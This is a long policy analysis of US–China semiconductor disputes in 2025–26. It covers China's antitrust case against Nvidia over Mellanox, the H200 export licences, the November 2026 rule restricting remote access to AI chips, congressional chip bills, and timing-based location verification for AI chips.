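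On 15 September 2025 SAMR announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken both the law and the conditions. It did not say which conditions, according to JURIST's *China finds Nvidia violated antimonopoly law in preliminary probe* (2025), and said it would investigate further before deciding on penalties. American and Chinese negotiators were about to start their second day of trade talks in Madrid, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025). *China accuses NVIDIA of violating anti-monopoly laws* (Quoc Duong, 2025) relays a report that SAMR had reached its conclusion several weeks earlier and held it back. If that second-hand report is right, someone chose the date with the talks in mind.

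Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, puts the possible fine at 1% to 10% of the previous year's revenue, but press reports disagree on whether that means revenue in China or worldwide. In the financial year before the finding, Nvidia's revenue was $17 billion in China and about $130 billion worldwide, so the fine could be anywhere from $170 million to $13 billion. SAMR could also restrict Nvidia's business in China, including its networking products.

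Nvidia replied in September 2025 that it obeyed the law "in all respects" and would cooperate with government agencies as they assessed "the impact of export controls on competition". In its quarterly filing of May 2026, Nvidia told investors that SAMR's finding concerned its compliance with US export controls. Those controls had required it to offer "degraded products" in China, which SAMR considered unfair discrimination against Chinese customers. Nvidia repeated the passage in August. *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's next filing is late because it has found weaknesses in its internal controls.

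Nvidia's explanation is probably right, at least about the main complaint. A company that misleads investors in its filings risks being sued, and Nvidia presumably knows from the investigators what they object to. But SAMR has not publicly confirmed the explanation, and Nvidia benefits from presenting itself as in trouble for obeying American law. SAMR may also have found breaches that Nvidia doesn't mention, such as bundling.

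### Why Nvidia can't satisfy both governments

If a Chinese cloud company had asked Nvidia in 2024 for the H100, its standard chip at the time for training large AI models, selling it without a licence would have broken US law. Nvidia could have offered the slower H20 instead, but it says SAMR treats that as discrimination. Offering nothing would have broken its promise to keep supplying the Chinese market. The German technology site heise observes that the controls also cut off some of Mellanox's equipment, because Nvidia builds it into servers that it may not export to China.

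Whether there is a real legal conflict depends on what "non-discriminatory" means. One condition bars Nvidia from treating customers who buy only processors worse than those who also buy network equipment. Nvidia can comply with that without breaking any American rule. SAMR's finding, as Nvidia describes it, instead compares buyers in China with buyers elsewhere, two groups that export controls are meant to treat differently. The duty to supply China on non-discriminatory terms can be read this way, but that reading goes well beyond the problem SAMR identified in 2020, that Nvidia might force customers to buy two products together.

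Only the governments can remove the conflict. SAMR could accept US law as an excuse or lift the conditions. BIS could license better chips, and to some extent it has, granting licences for the H20 from August 2025 and for small numbers of the more powerful H200 from February 2026. The Chinese government then restricted purchases of both, according to Nvidia's August filing. If its main concern were that Chinese companies were getting inferior chips, it would hardly have restricted the H200. The agencies may have different aims, since SAMR enforces competition law while other officials want data centres to buy Chinese processors. Either way, Nvidia can't resolve the charge against it by offering Chinese customers a better product.

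This conflict could also affect AI safety rules. If the United States required a limit or a monitoring feature only in chips for China, Nvidia would again be selling Chinese customers a different product than it sells elsewhere, and SAMR could object on the same grounds. A rule that applied to every country, or one that China had agreed to, would be much less open to that objection.

### The agreement that Moolenaar described

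On 2 December 2026, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, answered questions from two committees of the House of Representatives behind closed doors. In a statement about what he had heard, John Moolenaar, who chairs the committee on China, said Nvidia had secretly promised China's ruling party not to move "critical technology" to the United States (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026). He described the promise as a condition of the Mellanox purchase.

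Moolenaar did not specify which technology he meant, where it had to stay or whether Nvidia's commitment still applies, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Nvidia agreed not to move key tech to US*. Reuters could not establish whether the commitment is one of the two confidential conditions from 2020. Nvidia declined to comment, and SAMR did not immediately reply.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a partial answer at a Senate hearing the next day. The newsletter article *Huang Promised Beijing To Keep Israeli Tech Out of America* (Shalev, 2026) quotes him as telling Senator Jim Banks, "It wasn't a secret, it's a non-public agreement." Huang added that Nvidia had wanted to keep Mellanox's engineers in Israel. Mellanox had 2,500 people there when Nvidia bought it, by his count, and Nvidia now employs about 7,000 there.

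Some kind of agreement therefore seems to exist, but its terms are uncertain. Huang described what Nvidia wanted, not what it had promised. Moolenaar was summarising a private interview, and he used the same statement to call for new export-control laws by the end of the year. In 2020, Akin Gump's lawyers mentioned a rumour that the parties had discussed keeping Mellanox's research separate from Nvidia's, though they had found no evidence for it. A promise to keep development work in Israel would fit that rumour. China would have had an obvious reason to ask for such a promise, because US export rules are less able to restrict technology developed abroad with little American content.

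Nvidia has been able to apply to have the conditions removed since April 2026, but SAMR has not lifted them. If the agreement is one of the confidential conditions, Nvidia is still bound by it, and American officials may have been writing rules for the world's main supplier of AI chips without knowing everything it had promised the Chinese government.

### Micron, Synopsys, Qualcomm and the analogue-chip case

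The Chinese authorities had already used a security review against Micron, the largest US maker of memory chips. The Cyberspace Administration opened the review on 31 March 2023, the day Japan announced its own controls on chipmaking tools. Three months earlier, BIS had put YMTC, Micron's main Chinese competitor in one type of memory, on the Entity List. In May the regulator announced that Micron's products posed serious security risks and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. It published no technical evidence. Micron warned that it could lose about half its sales to customers headquartered in China, and Reuters reported in October 2025 that the company would stop supplying server chips to data centres there.

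China's leverage over Synopsys came from a merger review. The company had agreed in January 2024 to buy Ansys, which makes engineering simulation software, for $35 billion. By early summer 2025 it needed only China's approval. The Financial Times reported in June that SAMR had postponed its approval after BIS restricted sales of chip-design software. SAMR approved the purchase on 14 July, less than two weeks after BIS withdrew the restrictions. One condition requires Synopsys to honour its existing contracts with Chinese customers, so a new American ban on design software could put the company in much the same position as Nvidia.

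SAMR's case against Qualcomm has the clearest facts. Qualcomm wanted to buy Autotalks, an Israeli maker of chips for communication between vehicles. Autotalks was too small for automatic review, but SAMR told Qualcomm in March 2024 to notify the deal anyway. Qualcomm replied that it was dropping the purchase, then completed it in June 2025 without telling SAMR. SAMR opened its investigation on 10 October 2025, the day after MOFCOM extended its rare-earth controls to goods made abroad. On 12 October, SAMR announced that Qualcomm had admitted the facts of the case.

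The anti-dumping case concerns analogue chips, which are simple products that handle continuous signals such as voltages and have little to do with training AI. MOFCOM opened the case on 13 September 2025, two days before SAMR's finding against Nvidia. The Decoder's *China accuses Nvidia of antitrust violations tied to Mellanox deal* reports that it covers chips from several US firms, including Texas Instruments. The Chinese industry association that filed the complaint claimed that imports of these chips rose 37% between 2022 and 2024 while their price fell 52%.

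| Target | Case opened | Nearby measure by the US or an ally | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | 31 March 2023 | Japan announces tool controls the same day | Partial purchasing ban, May 2023 |
| Nvidia | 9 December 2024 | BIS chip package a week before | Preliminary finding, September 2025 |
| Synopsys and Ansys | Merger review, 2024–25 | BIS restricts design software, May 2025 | Approval with conditions, July 2025 |
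| US analogue chips | 13 September 2025 | BIS lists 23 Chinese companies a day before | Chinese promise to end it, November 2025 |
| Qualcomm | 10 October 2025 | BIS lists 16 companies two days before | Chinese promise to end it, November 2025 |

### What China promised at Busan

According to the White House's account of the Busan deal, dated 1 November 2025, China would take steps to terminate its investigations of US companies in the semiconductor supply chain, including the competition and anti-dumping cases. MOFCOM described this part of the deal more vaguely, as a consensus on handling the cases of certain companies. Neither government gave a date. In its account, the White House did not mention the Micron ban, which was already a final decision.

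China has not closed the Nvidia case. Thirteen months after the promise, Reuters reported that SAMR had still not announced its final findings. This falls short of what the White House described, although SAMR has not imposed a penalty. China's progress on the Qualcomm and analogue chip cases is less clear. Under Chinese rules, MOFCOM has a year to complete an anti-dumping investigation, or 18 months in special circumstances, so the analogue chip case can't run beyond 13 March 2027.

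China loses little by leaving the Nvidia case open. Nvidia has to disclose the case to investors as a business risk, and it must ask SAMR, the authority investigating it, to lift the Mellanox conditions. SAMR can fine the company or drop the case whenever relations with Washington change.

### Ordinary enforcement or retaliation

Chinese commentators present the Nvidia investigation as routine. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told Global Times that it was a "normal regulatory operation" not aimed at any particular company. In a fuller defence, Wei Shilin pointed out that promises about market behaviour, which make up most of the Mellanox conditions, are hard to supervise at a technology company. A trustee or an inspector may have noticed a problem.

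There is some basis for treating these cases as ordinary competition enforcement. SAMR set its conditions for Nvidia in 2020, and a company with more than nine-tenths of a market is a natural subject for a competition authority. American and French officials have also examined Nvidia's position. SAMR was already strict with chip mergers before the present dispute, and the first two mergers on which it imposed conditions in 2020 were both in semiconductors (Conventus Law, 2020). Any competition authority would probably investigate a company that told it a merger was off and then completed it, as Qualcomm did.

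Others see the cases as retaliation. Calcalist wrote that observers widely took the December 2024 investigation as a response to US restrictions on China's chip industry, and Fortune (2025) described a similar reading of the September finding. Their main evidence is the timing. The December 2024 investigation came one week after BIS issued its largest package of chip controls in about a year, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The timing of the Qualcomm and analogue-chip cases is weaker evidence of retaliation than the table suggests, because in the autumn of 2025 the United States was announcing new measures so often that almost any Chinese action would have come within days of one.

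The Busan deal is better evidence that China does not regard these cases purely as law enforcement. If it did, it would have had no reason to offer to end them in trade talks, especially before SAMR had finished investigating Nvidia. The Nvidia finding matters too because, if Nvidia's account is correct, SAMR is holding the company responsible for an American policy that SAMR objects to.

The two explanations are compatible. Most of the cases have some basis in Chinese law, and the Qualcomm case has a strong basis, but the law lets the authorities choose when to open a case, how much to explain and how long to take. They seem to have made those choices with the United States in mind. SAMR could still issue its final decision on Nvidia before the truce expires on 10 January, or wait to see what replaces it.

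## Chip controls during the 2026 truce

The United States both loosened and tightened its chip controls during the truce. In January 2026 BIS opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. In November, with the truce still in force, it restricted the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad. The new restriction suggests that the threat of a mineral cut-off did not dictate US chip policy.

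### The H200 licences

The H200 has nearly seven times the processing power of the H20, which the United States barred from sale to China and then allowed again in 2025. Unlike the H20, the H200 was well above Biden-era export limits, and BIS's default was to refuse licences to sell it to China. In December 2025, a few weeks after the Busan summit, Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January, introducing case-by-case review of applications for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips.

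The exporter can sell the chip to China only if it is on sale in the United States and making it for China does not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for US customers. The pre-publication text (BIS 2026) also requires the buyer to show adequate security procedures and requires an independent laboratory in the United States to check the chip's performance.

The testing requirement also lets the US government collect money. Taiwan's TSMC makes the H200, so the chips would otherwise not need to pass through the United States on their way to China. The government charges a 25% tariff when they arrive for testing, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but this tariff is charged on imports.

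The United States approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but sales began slowly. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, reported in late August that Nvidia had shipped its first H200s but still expected no data-centre revenue from China. In the quarter ending 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there, all from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the shipments had stopped, but did not say why or whether they would resume.

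Nvidia has not published the number of chips. If they cost $20,000 to $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would have bought 80,000 to 120,000. AsiaOne also reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, which is consistent with that range.

Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 more H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. At $20,000 each they would be worth $12 billion, five times what Nvidia reported for the quarter, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales or the figure is too high. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so any licensed chips stored there had already cleared American controls and needed only Beijing's approval to reach their buyers.

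### Minerals, revenue or lobbying

The main evidence that minerals explain the H200 decision is its timing. Trump announced it soon after meeting Xi, and Reuters describes the licensing arrangement as negotiated by the two governments. But the White House's published account of the Busan deal does not mention the H200, although it lists other American concessions, such as the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. China also left hundreds of thousands of H200s in warehouses, which it would be unlikely to do if it had used its mineral leverage to get them. Beijing may have wanted the right to buy the chips without wanting its companies to buy many, but that would be a small gain for such strong leverage.

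Revenue is an even weaker explanation for the decision. A 25% tariff on the whole $2.4 billion would have raised $600 million, a trivial sum for the US government. But the tariff made the decision easier to defend, as the 15% payment had done for H20 sales.

Lobbying is the best explanation for the January rule. AsiaOne reports that the rule followed months of pressure from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Huang argued, as he had for the H20, that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Beijing seems to have agreed, and it restricted the sales for that reason. Huang was therefore probably right that sales would create dependence, but he wrongly expected the Chinese government to allow it.

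The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, saw contradictory signals as early as January. Its paper *A Changing Export Control Landscape* observed that the government was reopening H200 sales just as Congress was becoming more interested in restricting Chinese access to chips through the cloud.

### Renting chips abroad

American export controls apply to goods, software and technology that someone sends abroad. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in a data centre in Malaysia and use them over the internet. In 2023, BIS had required licences for advanced chips going to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. It restated that requirement in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026). Advanced chips going to a Chinese-owned data centre in Singapore therefore needed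 a licence. The rules were less clear for a Singaporean company renting chips to Chinese customers.

BIS released a rule on such rentals on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so the public comments after it takes effect. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes two new licence requirements.

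The first covers data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea.

BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 758 H200s. If a Japanese data centre rented more than that to Chinese customers, anyone supplying it with more advanced chips would need a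 licence.

This is a low threshold for training large models. Harithas estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 processors. If they were Nvidia A100s, the usual choice at the time, their combined TPP was about 125 million, ten times the threshold. A Chinese company could try to rent 700 chips in each of several data centres, but BIS adds together centres that are networked to work as one. Separate centres would be useful for running finished models but much less useful for training a large one, because the processors have to exchange data constantly during training.

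The rule also applies to chips that left the United States long ago. If a data centre's owner switches from local customers to Chinese ones and crosses the threshold, that change of use needs a licence, even if the owner had no part in the original export. The rule has no de minimis exemption, so it still covers chips built into a foreign-made server. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, which is valuable to companies such as ByteDance.

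Under the second requirement, exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion to China higher than normal in these countries. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. A US cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor cannot. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or further licence rules.

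Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. A press report, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), instead applies the 90 days to pending and ongoing chip sales, but the law firm cites the provision itself. The firm also warns that BIS makes "contestable" statements in the rule about whether some earlier rentals were legal.

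Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, calls this the biggest tightening of technology controls in Trump's second term. Rhodium modelled how the controls would affect the ratio of AI computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese companies. In one scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent from large American cloud providers. In the other, the United States enforces the remote-access rule, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

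| US policy | Ratio in 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals through US cloud companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The choice of US policy will matter far more by 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly. If it grows fast, strict enforcement leaves the United States with a lead of 5 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, a modest gain for a policy that could provoke China to cut off mineral exports. The analysts expect fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House to keep US policy somewhere between the two policy scenarios.

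### Three weeks in November

BIS issued the rule three days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. The next day, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus the two presidents had reached, and that China would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), promised "necessary steps". Neither ministry named a measure or set a date.

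| November 2026 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Keeps the Affiliates Rule on hold until 10 January | Keeps its October 2025 export controls on hold until 10 January |
| 16 | Releases the remote-access rule | |
| 17 | | Threatens countermeasures |
| 19 | Remote-access rule takes effect; Trump meets Xi in Shenzhen | Xi hosts Trump |
| 23 | Lists Megaspeed and six other organisations in Southeast Asia | |
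| 24 | | Keeps its gallium and germanium ban on hold until 27 January |

In December 2024, MOFCOM banned gallium sales to the United States within a day of a BIS package of chip controls. This time it imposed no such ban, and five days after the rule took effect it extended a concession. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) presents the extension as an effort to avoid escalation after the summit.

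By then Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 and planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Scott Kennedy of CSIS told Ganglani that the main question was what conditions would extend the truce beyond January. He thought that export controls had replaced tariffs as the focus of the dispute and that talks might continue up to the deadline.

In September, Bessent was also discussing a channel through which the two governments would report AI incidents to each other. This would be much easier to set up than an agreement on chips, because neither side would have to give up an export control or open its data centres to inspection. It could operate while the chip dispute continued. But each government might hesitate to report an accident that revealed what its best systems could do, especially to a rival trying to restrict its computing power.

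### Whether the minerals restrained Washington

On one reading, China's leverage failed. The United States introduced a major new control while China could still have cut off American supplies of magnets and gallium, and China replied with a statement. BIS (2026) acknowledged in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Bessent, who heads the Treasury, also runs the trade talks with China and had dealt with the magnet shortage of 2025. His department went ahead even though few officials knew better than he did what China could do in return.

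Another possibility is that China is saving its leverage for January. It extended its suspensions by only two months, a point Bonnie Glaser stressed in an email to Voice of America. If China had retaliated in November, it would have lost the suspension of the Affiliates Rule and perhaps lower tariffs, whereas it lost little by waiting. The remote-access rule will not fully affect existing data centres until 17 February, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January, so Beijing can still press for changes before its companies lose computing power they already rent.

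Beijing may also object to the rule less than its ministries suggest. The government has been restricting H200 imports to make Chinese companies use Chinese processors. Companies could get around both that policy and the American one by renting American chips abroad, and the rule makes this harder.

A third reading is that the rule was a response to a scandal in the United States. Huang had resigned the week before its release, after reports of a relationship with a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company. According to Stan, American officials suspect that Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department had paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and had delayed putting the company on the Entity List for months. The Democrats had just won control of Congress, which made hostile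 hearings likely. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported a few days before the release that the rule could help the department answer its critics. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule on the day it appeared, in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

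But the scandal can't explain why the rule existed. In August, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had already described a plan that officials might share with industry as early as September. The scandal more likely explains why the rule came out in mid-November, shortly before a summit, and why the Treasury took it over from the Commerce Department. The delay since September could reflect caution about China, because Bessent was negotiating the truce's extension at the time. It could equally reflect the Commerce Department's reluctance to act against Nvidia's interests.

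The scandal weakened Nvidia's lobbying power only briefly. The company's board reinstated Huang on 23 November after Trump intervened, though *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026) describes pressure from both governments on its Chinese business. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List the same day.

BIS's decisions in November suggest that China's mineral leverage protects the specific concessions China has bargained for, and little else. On 9 November BIS extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, which was part of the Busan deal. A week later it restricted rented computing, which no published account describes as part of the deal, but left the H200 licences in place. BIS would not have issued that restriction if the leverage held US chip policy as a whole in place. But the leverage seems to have had some effect, because BIS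 otherwise had little reason to keep suspending a rule that closed a gap in its own controls.

There will be more evidence in January. If the United States weakens the remote-access rule in return for an extended truce, the second reading will look right, and the rule will have become something to bargain with, like the H20 ban. If the truce continues and the rule stays in place, China will have accepted a larger tightening of controls than the one it retaliated against in October 2025.

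### China's own list of AI technologies

China has also begun to extend its controls from minerals to AI. On 16 October 2026 MOFCOM proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, software agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that exporters would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and exporters of other open-source technology would get simpler licensing. MOFCOM said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

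Until MOFCOM adopts a final list, companies must register exports of technologies on the draft list in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Registration gives the ministry information about who is buying Chinese AI technology, much as the gallium licences did for metals.

The United States restricts Chinese companies' remote access to its chips, whereas China would leave remote access to its models open. Each government is protecting its strength, since China wants foreigners to use its models and the United States has a large lead in computing power. The two governments have also moved in opposite directions on the models themselves. In its November rule, BIS deleted a control on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The Biden administration had introduced the control in January 2025, and the Trump administration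 had declined to enforce it.

The Chinese list gives Beijing much less leverage than rare earths do, because foreign developers can choose from many models, and the most widely used Chinese ones are open-source releases that the draft exempts. The draft's misuse provisions could matter more for safety, because they would give Beijing a legal basis for blocking the export of a dangerous model.

### Bills to limit the president's discretion

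Some members of Congress want to stop the president from trading away chip controls. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act after Trump announced the H200 decision. The bill would require BIS to refuse licences for any chip more powerful than the H200, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, according to Tech Policy Press. BIS would also have to refuse any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that came close to the performance limits, so that Nvidia could not design another H20. Congress could block sales of the remaining chips, as it can with arms exports.

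Trump's AI adviser David Sacks publicly opposed the bill. According to Tech Policy Press, Mast accused Nvidia of trying to sell millions of advanced chips to firms he called Chinese military companies, such as Alibaba and Tencent. The committee approved the bill by a large majority in January 2026.

In 2025 the Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting, but Congress dropped it from the final law. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over remote access. BIS has since used a 2018 law to address remote access by regulating the chips in a data centre instead of the rental service. An administration can withdraw that kind of rule as quickly as it can issue one.

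None of these bills has become law, and Moolenaar was still calling for new export-control legislation on 2 December. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a week before the truce runs out. Any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new, Democratic-controlled Congress. The same applies to the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location.

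Mast's bill would make controls on the most powerful chips less subject to bargaining, since Trump could not offer China what the law forbade. But China would still control its minerals, so in another shortage the president would have to offer something else, such as lower tariffs or a permanent end to the Affiliates Rule, or wait while factories closed. The bill would also make it harder to offer China better chips in exchange for inspections or limits on training, if the two governments ever negotiated an AI safety agreement.

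## Location checks on AI chips

Of the chip bills before Congress, the Chip Security Act comes closest to what AI safety researchers want. It would make exporters confirm where their chips are. This would help catch smugglers, and similar checks could help two governments verify each other's promises about AI. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, set out the method in 2024 in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. They expected it to support export controls and make other kinds of regulation possible.

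### Timing a chip's reply

Recent AI chips hold a secret cryptographic key, which they use to sign messages and prove their identity. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable challenge and times the signed reply. Light in glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways. If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the greatest possible distance to the chip is

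*d* = 200 × *t* / 2 = 100*t* km

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within about 1,000 km. If the chip spent some of that time signing the message, it is even closer.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that its buyer has declared to be in Malaysia. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be in China. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is roughly 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds over optical fiber. Even over a radio link, which carries signals at almost 300 km per millisecond, a chip that replied within 10 milliseconds could be no more than 1,500 km away.

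A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away, the network may be busy, or the owner may be delaying the signal on purpose. The method also works poorly near borders. Hanoi is about 150 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.5 milliseconds to rule China out, and ordinary internet routing can take longer than that.

Using several landmarks can narrow the area, although *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists combining their estimates as a technical difficulty. One approach uses past delays to calculate the most likely region. This gives a finer estimate but is easier to fool, because an owner could lease a private cable faster than the usual route. Georgetown's CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K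 GPUs* (2026).

The checks are cheap. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. Avellar and Grunewald also rated the alternatives:

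| Method | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing shipping documents | Low | Smugglers can forge them |
| Inspecting the data centre | High | Expensive, and staff can stage a visit |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | AI can generate false video |
| Recalling randomly chosen chips to a US embassy within a day or two | High | Needs a register of chips and trained embassy staff |
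| Timing replies | High | Does not cover chips in transit or storage |

In a 2026 criminal case, US prosecutors allege that men linked to the server maker Super Micro shipped equipment illegally to China and tried to deceive inspectors with dummy servers bearing copied serial numbers. A dummy would have failed a location check because it could not sign the landmark's challenge. CSET found timed replies more cost-effective than inspections and recommended combining them with a few visits.

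### What the timing leaves out

A timed reply shows roughly where a chip is, but not who is using it or for what. Every chip in a Malaysian data centre could pass the check while a Chinese company rented them all, a practice BIS restricted in November 2026. The check also doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Whether a location is suspicious depends on the export rules at the time. An H200 in Shanghai was almost certainly contraband in December 2025, but from mid-January 2026 it could have been there under licence.

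A well-equipped owner might also copy a chip's identity. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) that someone with physical access could extract the chip's secret key using laboratory tools such as ion beams. The owner could then move the chip and leave behind a decoy that signs replies with the extracted key.

Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes parts of the chip try to update a shared counter at the same time, and the order in which the updates go through differs from chip to chip. In a test on 24 H200s, the program identified chips correctly 98.8% of the time from one run, and every time from the better of two runs.

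But each run took about 2.9 seconds. If the running time varied by 1%, the uncertainty would be 29 milliseconds, or 2,900 km. An owner who sped up the chip could gain a similar margin. Tee and Happel acknowledge this problem and say the method needs much more testing, so for now the stored key is the practical option.

### The Chip Security Act

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Eight House members from both parties introduced their version on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would require exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

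The bill made little progress until the Super Micro indictment. A week later, on 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade groups wanted proof that the technology worked at global scale before the law took effect. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety laws, replied that these groups were opposing the deployment that could provide this proof.

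Nvidia seems to have had fewer doubts in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor of the bill, said the company's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster had an interest in saying so, and Nvidia put nothing in writing, but the company's software makes his account believable.

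In July 2026 Senate leaders planned to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, along with the AI OVERWATCH Act and a bill on chipmaking equipment, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news story on Senator Jim Banks's website. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the plan on 3 December, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the three bills could be included without any other lawmaker's approval. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the bill now has a good chance of becoming law as part of this one.

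However, it may not put a location check in every exported chip. Faisal describes a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring. Newsroom America lists inspections, company statements and timed signals as possible ways to comply. The Commerce Department could therefore accept paperwork and site visits, as it largely does now.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia introduced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. Data-centre operators could use it to monitor their processors. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* says the company was responding to demands from the White House and Congress. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia was developing a location check based on communication delays between a chip and Nvidia's servers.

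On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence software for "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI processors) outside the United States. The software already covered more than 100,000 processors, roughly the number of H200s that Nvidia seems to have sold to China in a single quarter.

Nvidia did not give a start date or say what would happen to an operator that declined. Voltgrid News reports that the signed identity reports work only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not on the H200. The requirement applies to companies that openly run rental businesses, but smugglers often buy through resellers. The requirement is still a considerable change from the industry's position in March, and it gives the Commerce Department a working system to build on if the Act passes.

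### The summons over the H20

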